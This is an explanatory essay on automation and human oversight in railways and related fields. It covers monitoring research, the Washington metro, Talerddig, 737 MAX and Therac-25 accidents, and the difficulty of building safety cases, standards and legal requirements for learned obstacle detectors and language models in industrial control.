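Bickell gives the example of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew had lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at that height, because autopilots normally do the flying there.

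A recent medical study suggests that skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

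### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Monitoring is hard even for someone with fresh skills. Young (2019), an inspector at RAIB, warns in the presentation *Railway automation* that people become worse at detecting problems after only 20 to 30 minutes.

In the classic experiment, from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank dial. The pointer made a double jump twelve times every half hour, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that.

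A driver supervising an automatic metro train has other tasks, such as operating the doors, which probably help the driver stay alert. But the driver may wait years for a problem that they need to notice.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor automation while doing other work. In a simulated cockpit, 24 volunteers had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that dealt with engine faults. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures. "Complacency" may therefore be a slightly unfair word, because people were giving their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

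In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it was working, but when it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when the system chose what to do as well as analysing information.

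The time people need to take over also varies widely. In a driving simulator, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would give the slowest ones far too little time. At 60 km/h, a metro train travels about 430 m in 25.7 seconds.

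### Is partial automation the worst place to stop?

These findings are the best argument for automating the whole job. If people are bad at monitoring and at taking over, it seems foolish to design a job that consists of both. Young's examples include a 2018 accident at Notting Hill Gate in London, where a train dragged a passenger caught in its doors. On that line, a computer drives between stations and a person in the cab checks the doors before departure. At Bastille, laser sensors do part of that check.

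But a poor monitor doesn't necessarily make partial automation worse than a human driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 station stops, and a computer makes one once in a million. A person monitoring the computer catches only a third of its mistakes. The rate of mistakes that nobody catches is then:

> 10⁻⁶ × 2/3 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.5 million

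This is 150 times better than the driver alone. For partial automation to be worse than the driver alone, the computer would have to make a dangerous mistake more often than about once in 6,700 stops. Partial automation becomes dangerous when the computer is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still needs their help.

Removing the monitor in this example would make things slightly worse, because the rate would rise to 1 in a million. Full automation is safer only if it removes mistakes that the monitor introduces, or if the designers also improve the equipment. RATP improved the equipment on line 1, with the platform doors and the sensors at Bastille. A railway that only removed its drivers would miss any problems they had been catching.

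RATP Dev's study presents a strong version of the case for full automation. It draws on more than 30 interviews, mostly with people who plan, build, finance or run automated metros. One of them, Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP, expects every metro line to become fully automated eventually. But he recommends grade 3, with an attendant on the train, as an intermediate step for some existing lines because it avoids the high cost of platform doors.

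### People as a source of safety

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others developed in the 2000s, focuses instead on what is lost when people are removed. Accident statistics, like SPAD figures, leave out the times when people notice something odd and adjust to it. Designers who remove the people also remove these adjustments, and they can't see that loss in advance from the statistics. Examples include the driver who reported the missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line and the supervisor who found the leak at Three Mile Island.

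This argument is less helpful for deciding whether to keep a driver on a particular line, because nobody knows how often such rescues happen or how many depend on someone being in the cab. Railways could learn more by recording the hazards that drivers report or avoid, as they already record signals passed at danger.

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, asked British railway staff about automation. All the staff thought that driving a train was fundamentally different from driving a car. A train driver has to know kilometres in advance where the signals, level crossings and stations are, whereas a car driver can react to signals as they appear. The staff were cautious about removing drivers but liked technology that would help them, such as displays projected onto the windscreen.

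Hunter and colleagues interviewed only eight people, whom they recruited through the drivers' union Aslef, and the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility supported the work. The interviews can't show what British drivers in general think, or whether they are right. Still, the participants had between 2 and 50 years' experience, and some had designed routes or trained other drivers.

Their point about route knowledge is probably a weaker case for keeping drivers than it sounds. Computers can easily store information such as signal positions and speed limits, and ETCS already uses it. A better case comes from another interview question, about the strangest thing anyone had found on the track. Designers can't list every object that might fall off a building the way they can put every level crossing into a database.

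One of the union's safety staff pointed out that when a railway closes a line because of a possible danger, some passengers will drive instead, which is much riskier per kilometre. The participant said that nobody discusses this risk and that it should count. An automatic system that treats a stopped train as safe does not account for it, but an experienced controller or the people who write the closure rules might.

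### What to do before the job is finished

Young suggests keeping the driver actively in control of the train, with automation in support, until equipment can replace the driver completely. He accepts equipment that can override the driver when it works in the background as protection, but when a system takes over the driving, he generally wants the person to be able to override it.

A driver under ETCS fits this rule well, because the driver keeps practising while the computer does the monitoring, which would bore a person. Automatic driving with a person watching fits it much less well, although it lets trains run closer together. Bickell describes plans to use automatic driving on Thameslink, a main line through central London, to fit more trains through its busiest section. Drivers would have to be ready at any moment to switch between four ways of working, from watching the computer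 drive to driving cautiously by sight. Under Young's rule, a railway might have to give up some of that extra capacity until it no longer needed the driver as a backup.

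## Accidents in which the automatic system was wrong

Railways keep a driver as a backup partly in case the automatic system makes a mistake. Investigators and researchers have closely studied accidents involving such mistakes on two railways, in one type of airliner and in one type of hospital machine. Someone was at the controls each time, so these cases also show how much that person could do.

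### Washington, 2009: a train that disappeared

In 2009, trains on the Washington metro normally ran automatically between stations while an operator watched from the cab. Track circuits detected the trains, and the control system used that information to send each train a speed command. A command of 0 mph stopped the train, whether a computer or a person was driving.

In these track circuits, a transmitter sent a coded signal along the rails, and a train's axles kept the signal from reaching the receiver. The design was safe only if any valid-looking signal at the receiver had come through the rails. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this assumption failed near Fort Totten station. The circuit's electronics had begun to generate a stray signal that mimicked the real one,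 so the receiver reported clear track even when a train was there.

On the afternoon of 22 June, the operator of train 214 was driving by hand and slowing repeatedly behind another train. On the faulty stretch, the control system stopped detecting his train, so it stopped sending speed commands. His display dropped to 0 mph and the train stopped. He thought this was because of the train ahead, which was standing at the next station.

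Behind him, train 112 was under automatic control. Its speed command fell from 55 mph to zero, but after 39 seconds it returned to 55, because the control system no longer had a record of a train in front. Train 112 accelerated and hit the stationary train about 48 seconds later. Its operator and eight other people on board died.

Fail-safe design contributed to the accident. Faster trains had rolled across the faulty stretch before they could stop. Train 214 was moving slowly, so when it lost its speed command it stopped within that stretch, where the equipment could not detect it.

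Neither operator had much chance to prevent the collision. In heavy traffic, a command of 0 mph looks normal. The operator of train 112 apparently pressed the emergency brake button, but a train that brakes from 55 mph at 1.3 m/s² after a 2-second delay needs about 280 m to stop.

In 2005, the same kind of fault hid trains near Rosslyn station from the automatic system, but operators saw the trains ahead and braked in time. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had had the problem since at least 1988. After the 2005 incident, Metro engineers wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision was familiar with it. A crew had worked on the Fort Totten circuit five days before that collision, and the better test would have revealed the fault.

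After the collision, the metro switched to manual driving. Apart from a trial on the Red Line that began in 2014, automatic driving did not return until December 2024, and it reached the last lines in June 2025. Manual driving gave operators a reason to keep watching the track, but they still depended on the same track circuits for their speed commands. Train 214 was already being driven manually when it stopped. The NTSB made recommendations to six other American transit systems that used the same manufacturer's circuits.

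The near-collisions at Rosslyn are good evidence for having someone in the cab who can brake. The operator of train 112 could also brake, but she had no sign that the speed command was wrong until the other train came into view.

An earlier accident on the same metro is better evidence for giving operators discretion. In January 1996, during a blizzard, a train ran past the platform at Shady Grove and hit a parked train about 470 feet beyond it, killing the operator, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 With Standing Train* (1996). Managers had ordered operators to use automatic driving at all times. The speed set by the automatic system would have been safe on dry rails, and an operator allowed to drive by hand could have slowed down earlier for the snow.

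### Talerddig, 2024: brakes without grip

ETCS, which continuously supervises a train's speed, can apply the brakes but cannot make the wheels grip. On level track, a train that brakes through its wheels cannot slow down faster than friction allows:

> a ≤ μg

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail, and *g* is 9.81 m/s². The trains at Talerddig normally slow at 0.88 m/s² under full braking, which requires a *μ* of at least 0.09. British guidance gives 0.05 to 0.09 as typical of a damp autumn morning. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) estimates about 0.06 for the rails that evening.

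The westbound train was due to stop in a passing loop while an eastbound train went by. It was approaching too fast for the 50 km/h limit at the loop's entrance, so ETCS applied full braking at 91 km/h, about 640 m before the stopping point. With normal grip, the train would have stopped in about 360 m, but the wheels slid and the train passed the stopping point at 54 km/h. That implies an average deceleration of only 0.32 m/s², at which the train would have needed about 1,000 m to stop.

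Beyond the loop, the line falls by 1 m in every 56 m. On that slope, gravity accelerates a train at about 0.18 m/s², and the rails were so slippery that the brakes could do little more than cancel that acceleration. The train slid downhill with its brakes fully applied and hit the other train at 39 km/h, 1,080 m past its stopping point.

#### An assumption in the paperwork

Engineers knew that rails could be slippery. A 2010 Network Rail document said that allowing for every level of grip would make the system too cautious, so drivers would have to adapt when grip was very low. ETCS can also use a different braking calculation when it receives information about poor grip, but a 2011 government letter said the line did not need this function.

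Yet the engineers also used ETCS to justify less protection. British signalling normally keeps 180 m of track clear beyond a stopping point in case a train overruns. At Talerddig the margin was 81 m, because ETCS was supposed to prevent longer overruns. A seven-page risk assessment covered the line as a whole, not individual locations. It quoted a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance. The standard behind the assessment excluded overruns caused by slippery rails.

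The trains therefore depended heavily on their sanders for grip. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies involved had recognised this. The automatic sander on the westbound train probably failed because of an intermittent electrical fault. It had released sand when staff tested it the day before, but the button they pressed bypassed the part of the circuit where investigators later found faults.

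#### What the driver could have done

The driver also had an emergency sander, which they could operate by striking a plunger. RAIB's simulations suggest that the train would have stopped just past its stopping point if the driver had used the sander as soon as ETCS applied the emergency brake. The driver said that using it had not occurred to them. They expected the grip to improve, as it had before, and called the signaller to report that the train was sliding. They did not remember being trained to use the emergency sander, and the cab simulator that Network Rail had provided when ETCS was introduced was no longer available.

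The driver had also released the brakes for about 5.5 seconds shortly before ETCS intervened. If they had kept braking lightly, the train would have overrun by only about 30 m. But the display probably hadn't shown the early warnings for the 50 km/h limit, because it was still showing those for an earlier limit. ETCS interventions had also become routine. The other train involved had recorded 17 in the previous 21 days.

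The driver was already free to brake earlier and to use the emergency sander, so more discretion would not have helped. Better training and clearer warnings might have helped, and so might more automation. ETCS could apply the emergency brake by itself, but only the driver could set off the sander. Linking the sander to the emergency brake would probably have prevented the collision, although staff have to take a train out of service to recharge the sander after each use.

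RAIB made nine recommendations in June 2026, including that Network Rail review the assumptions behind its simple risk assessments and improve protection against overruns in future software-based systems. RAIB had already asked Network Rail in 2007 to review its assumptions about grip under this kind of signalling, and the regulator reported in 2014 that the work was done.

### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the second barrier

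The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft tend to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepted this because of how Boeing had rated the hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload but would not destroy the aircraft. That rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem immediately and correct it.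 A potentially catastrophic failure would have required protection against any single fault, so in effect Boeing relied on the pilots instead of a second sensor.

Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the tests left out the false warnings that a faulty angle sensor would also cause. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

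#### Three crews with the same problem

On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia because an angle sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

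The same fault occurred on the next crew's flight. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used switches on the control wheel to bring it back up, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully correct the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then told pilots to turn off the stabiliser motor if this happened, and to leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew turned it off, but MCAS had already pushed the nose so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Moving the stabiliser by hand is very difficult at high speed. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The crew briefly used it to raise the nose, but MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all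 157 people on board.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review. The redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and leaves the pilots able to overcome it with the control column. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault might trigger before they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

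The pilots would probably have saved both aircraft if MCAS had been easier to override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled this response for MCAS. The pilots could still turn off the stabiliser motor, but they first had to work out that this was necessary while facing several misleading warnings. One of the three crews succeeded, which shows that recovery was possible. That proportion is far below what the safety assessment assumed, though three flights are too few to estimate a rate.

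### Therac-25: a safeguard replaced by software

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with radiation. It could aim a weak beam of electrons directly at the patient, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the X-ray equipment was not in place.

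The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks to prevent this combination. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that the Therac-25 relied on the computer alone for safety. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Leveson's *Medical Devices* points out that information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete, because nobody officially investigated the accidents.

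One of the overdoses happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program missed corrections made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the machine produced the strong beam used for X-rays.

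The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and suggested that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often had minor faults, and the operator could continue after many of them by pressing a single key, so she pressed it. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second dose hit him. He died about five months later.

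Three weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient there. The hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault by typing quickly. The manufacturer had been unable to reproduce it.

The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because its software contained the same mistake as the Therac-25's. When students in Chicago typed fast enough to trigger it, the hardware interlocks shut the machine down and blew fuses, and nobody received an overdose.

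Fixing that mistake did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different error. A counter returned to zero every 256th time it increased, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. The manufacturer's final changes included an independent check on the turntable's position and hardware that could shut off the beam.

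The operator at Tyler needed less discretion. She should not have been able to continue by pressing one key after a fault she had no way to understand. The physicist needed the authority to stop using the machine and investigate, and he had time to do both.

Some modern machines may have a less obvious version of the same weakness. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so the backups may not be independent.

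### Can a reliable system be unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, argues that engineers often confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it usually does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Software that follows a dangerous specification perfectly is therefore reliable but unsafe.

These accidents support her distinction:

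| Accident | Kind of cause | What malfunctioned | What worked as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Wrong-side sensor fault | Track circuit | Automatic driving |
| Talerddig | Physical assumption outside its range | Probably the automatic sander | ETCS and the brakes |
| 737 MAX | Misjudged hazard | Angle sensor | MCAS |
| Therac-25 | Independent barrier removed | No physical part, as far as anyone knows | The computer, which ran its faulty program as written |

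Making the equipment in the last column more reliable would not have prevented any of these accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that most computer-related accidents have involved "errors in the software requirements", such as conditions that the developers left out, rather than coding errors. Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors did contribute. They also describe most accidents as "system accidents", which arise from complex interactions between components and activities. Andrew Hall, Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, similarly linked the Talerddig accident to interactions between parts of the railway system.

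Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. For each command a system can give, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too soon. They then ask how that could happen even if nothing broke. For MCAS, one dangerous command is to push the nose down when the wing's angle is normal. An analyst who asked what could cause this would soon find that MCAS relied on a single sensor, whatever the sensor's failure rate.

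#### The case for numbers

Engineers who defend quantified targets reasonably reply that a tolerable hazard rate covers a whole dangerous event, so it can include any interactions between parts that engineers have identified. Numbers also help engineers decide which weakness to fix first and when they have enough protection.

A more honest calculation might have exposed the problem with MCAS. Aviation guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) and a catastrophic one about once in a billion (10⁻⁹ per hour). If MCAS activated falsely as often as the "major" rating allowed, pilots could fail to recover from at most 1 in 10,000 false activations without exceeding the catastrophic limit. Writing down that figure would have given someone reason to ask for evidence that pilots could achieve it.

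The same is true of Talerddig. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train makes one approach an hour, needs sand to stop on 1 approach in 1,000, and has a broken sander 1 time in 100. If these are independent, it overruns at a rate of:

> 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is 5,000 times the rate in the risk assessment. On this view, both accidents show the danger of leaving something out of the calculation, and they are not evidence that calculating is itself dangerous.

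The Therac-25 shows why this reply is incomplete. In 1983, the manufacturer's safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it didn't justify the figure and left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer suspected a turntable switch, changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima received this change in September and gave a patient an overdose in December. People recognised that malfunction only after they understood the later accidents.

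An unsupported number can do more harm than no number, because it makes people less willing to believe that an accident has happened. Leveson's questions are a better way to find what a calculation leaves out, but they don't show how often those things will happen or how much to spend on preventing them. Engineers can use her method to find the dangerous interactions, then estimate how likely they are and state where they have no data. It would be hard to prove that this reduces accidents, because serious accidents are already rare in the industries most likely to try it.

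## Why learned models do not fit the same safety argument

After each of these accidents, investigators could compare what the equipment did with what engineers had written down, even when the written requirement was wrong. If the equipment had used a learned model, they would have had much less to compare its behaviour with.

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. For an interlocking, engineers specify what it must do, review the design, test it, follow strict methods to keep design mistakes rare, and calculate how often the parts will fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that modern AI systems disrupt nearly all the premises of such a case. For example, when a learned model has to spot obstacles on an open main line, the conventional argument meets difficulties at every step.

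### A detector at the front of the train

Suppose a railway wants to run trains with nobody watching the track ahead. A camera takes ten pictures a second. A learned model scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely the line is to be blocked, and the brakes come on if the score passes 0.5. To make the model, developers collect pictures and pay people to mark the obstacles in them. A training program then adjusts millions of the model's internal numbers until the scores mostly agree with the marks.

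Seeing a person on the track in time is hard because a train at 160 km/h needs about 1,320 m to stop. Even at 1,000 m, a person half a metre across is only about two pixels wide in the image from a camera with a 30-degree view and 2,000 pixels across. A lens with a 5-degree view increases that to about 11 pixels, but it covers a strip only 87 m wide, so the track can leave the view on a bend.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), by Josh Hunter's team at the University of York, reports a small check at a shorter range. The team trained a standard detector on a public set of railway images and tested it on British images taken 400 m from green signals. It made no valid detections. The team found this unsurprising, because the public images had lower resolution and concentrated on obstacles and track, not distant signals. The check is therefore weak evidence about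 how well a purpose-built obstacle detector would do, but it shows how badly a model can perform when the images in service differ from those in training.

### Specifying an obstacle

An engineer might begin with the rule "stop for any object more than 30 cm high in the space the train will pass through". That rule would stop the train for an empty cardboard box, but not for a steel plate lying across the rails or a child running towards them. The engineer could keep adding exceptions, but even a perfect definition would describe physical objects. The detector receives only pixels, and nobody knows how to write down the connection between pixels and objects.

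The marked pictures therefore serve as a specification. The people marking them have to decide, for instance, whether a track worker standing just clear of the train counts as an obstacle. If two of them disagree, testers have no agreed answer to test against.

Developers can at least specify the conditions in which the model should work, called its operational design domain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that inspects welds in photographs. Its domain sets limits on brightness and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 mm. A factory can measure all of these. A train can measure its speed and the brightness of the scene, but it has no instrument that reliably detects when an object ahead is unlike anything in the training pictures.

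The York team prefers to list the hazards that any system can expect to meet on a particular route, rather than those that one system can handle. This seems right, because a list based on a system's abilities will tend to leave out its weaknesses. Someone still has to think of each hazard, though, and a list for Taichung would probably not have included a falling crane.

### A design made of numbers

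The program that runs the model is fairly short, and a second engineer can check it. But it mostly multiplies and adds, and its response to a picture of a person depends on millions of numbers set during training. None of these numbers has a label such as "person" or "orange clothing", so the engineer has nothing to check against a control table.

Developers have tools for explaining a model's answers. One highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. In an example that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce, it highlights the wheels and their frame in a picture that a model had classified as a train. But they warn that such explanations only approximate how the model reached its answer, and can mislead. For safety work, they would currently trust only models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Such models are far too simple to find a person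 in a camera image.

### When has anyone tested enough?

Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that their tests have run. The detector runs nearly every line of its program for every picture, so a single test reaches almost full coverage without checking much. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, treats this measure as inapplicable to AI.

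Testers could try to cover situations instead. Twenty kinds of object, ten distances, eight kinds of weather, six kinds of light and 50 backgrounds make 480,000 combinations. Taking ten pictures of each, 4.8 million in all, would be a lot of work but feasible. However, the combinations would include a worker in orange beside an orange wagon only if somebody had thought to list the colours of clothes and wagons.

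Proof offers some help. Researchers can build models whose score changes by at most *K* times the change in the picture, for a chosen way of measuring that change. Suppose *K* is 2 and a picture scores 0.9, which is 0.4 above the threshold. The smallest change that could bring the score down to the threshold is then:

> (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2

No smaller change, whether electrical noise or a sticker designed by an attacker, can make the detector miss that obstacle. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using such guarantees to decide when to accept an answer and when to fall back on another method. But the guarantee covers only pictures very close to one that somebody has already checked. If the model missed the worker in that picture, the same mathematics would guarantee that it also missed him in every similar one.

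### Failures that repeat but need statistics

That miss would be a systematic failure, and an identical model on a second computer would repeat it. Standards are based on the assumption that engineers who find such a mistake can trace its cause and remove it. The detector's developers can only add more pictures of workers beside wagons and train it again. Retraining changes numbers throughout the model and may make it worse at recognising other things.

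Engineers can only estimate how common the detector's undiscovered failures are, as they do with worn relays. But a relay's failure rate depends on things that change slowly, such as its age and how often it switches, while the detector's depends on what is on the track, which can change quickly.

Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles of familiar kinds and half of those unlike anything in its training. If 1% of real obstacles are unfamiliar, the overall rate is:

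> 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

This is six times the rate for familiar obstacles, and the 1% of obstacles that are unfamiliar account for more than 80% of the misses. Test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures would contain few or no unfamiliar obstacles, so the tests might well show a miss rate of 0.1%.

The rate can also change while the model stays the same, for example if a dry summer turns the grass brown or a freight company repaints its wagons. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues think detecting such a shift is feasible. Responding to it is harder, because retraining is slow and expensive and may require a new definition of the operating conditions. Retraining also produces a different model, which needs testing again.

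### From accuracy to failures per hour

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, write that railways currently use AI only for tasks that are not safety-critical. Their reason is that AI models are typically designed for an accuracy of 80 to 99%, while even the loosest safety integrity level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

Accuracy is the share of pictures that the model gets right, while the safety figure is a rate per hour. Nearly all of the 36,000 pictures in an hour show empty track, where a mistake causes a false alarm rather than a collision, so a 1% error rate does not mean 360 dangerous failures an hour.

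Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the obstacle is in view for five seconds while there is still time to brake. Then only about one picture in 7 million contains an obstacle. A useless program that always reported clear track would be more than 99.9999% accurate.

The useful question is how often the detector misses an obstacle in all 50 of those pictures. If it misses 10% of individual pictures and the misses are independent, the answer is 0.1⁵⁰, which is practically never. If the misses are completely linked, because whatever hides the obstacle in one picture hides it in all of them, the answer is 10%. Suppose instead that the detector cannot recognise a share *q* of obstacles at any point, and misses each picture of the others with probability *p*. With obstacles arriving at a rate *r* per hour and *n* pictures of each, the hazard rate is:

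> r × [q + (1 − q) × pⁿ]

With *r* = 10⁻⁴, *q* = 1%, *p* = 10% and *n* = 50, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nearly all of that comes from *q*, just as shared failures dominated the calculation for a pair of protective devices. Cutting *p* from 10% to 1% would reduce misses on individual pictures of recognisable obstacles tenfold but barely change the hazard rate.

To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same *r*, *q* must be no more than 1 in 100,000. Because *t* trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3/*t*, testers would have to show the detector 300,000 different obstacles without a single miss. Encountering that many in service would take 3 × 10⁹ hours. Testers could stage them much faster, but the result would be valid only if the staged obstacles were a fair sample of what really ends up on railways. For accidents that typically affect very few people, the common European target is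 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would require 3,000 obstacles.

False alarms matter too. If the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in one picture in a million, and these errors are independent, a train makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. A railway with 1,000 trains running would have about 36 such stops an hour, or about 360 for every real obstacle. Requiring several pictures in a row to agree would prevent most of these stops but delay braking for real obstacles.

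So the figures compared in the Alstom paper are not equivalent, and a detector that misses one in ten pictures of obstacles could in principle be very safe. The paper's conclusion still seems right when the detector is a train's only protection against obstacles, because nobody has a practical way to show that *q* is small enough.

Railways can also reduce *r*. If fences and radar at level crossings made obstacles a hundred times rarer, the detector could meet the same target with a *q* a hundred times larger. Driverless metros reduce *r* almost as far as possible.

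### What the standards ask

European railway standards are of little help in certifying such a detector. The York team cites earlier research that found no concrete pathway in them for machine learning in autonomous train control.

TR 5469 covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe its main recommendations as protective system designs, more robust training, and monitoring during operation. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and does not set requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet.

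A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*, a project outline from the German standards body DIN, it covers the same three subjects and is meant to be used alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed voting on it in April 2026.

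Aviation regulators are moving in stages. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on learned models that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later. A US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap from the same year also recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes models that stop learning before approval from models that keep learning in service, because the latter would keep changing after they were approved.

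### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July. An AI system is now a "safety component" if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An obstacle detector clearly qualifies, but a program that advises drivers how to save electricity probably doesn't.

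The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses to be high-risk. For trains, though, the requirements apply only indirectly, because the Act leaves railways largely to their own legislation. *Article 106* requires the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes certain rail rules about AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, makes a similar change to aviation law and requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the rules for machinery.

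Makers of products such as lifts and medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which adds that lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than waiting for technical standards. That date doesn't apply to train makers, who have to wait for the Commission's rules. The Act doesn't set a tolerable failure rate, so a manufacturer can't use it to work out how good an obstacle detector has to be.

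### Language models in industrial control

Unlike an obstacle detector, which has one narrow job, a large language model has no fixed list of tasks. These models generate text and can also operate software, and companies have begun to consider using them in power stations and waterworks.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information that operators might act on.

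The guidance allows for some uses of AI, such as small, pre-trained models that run inside local controllers and detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. According to the guidance, language models will probably be used mostly in business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. It recommends one-way connections, so that an AI system can receive the plant's data without a permanent way into the plant. It also advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control.

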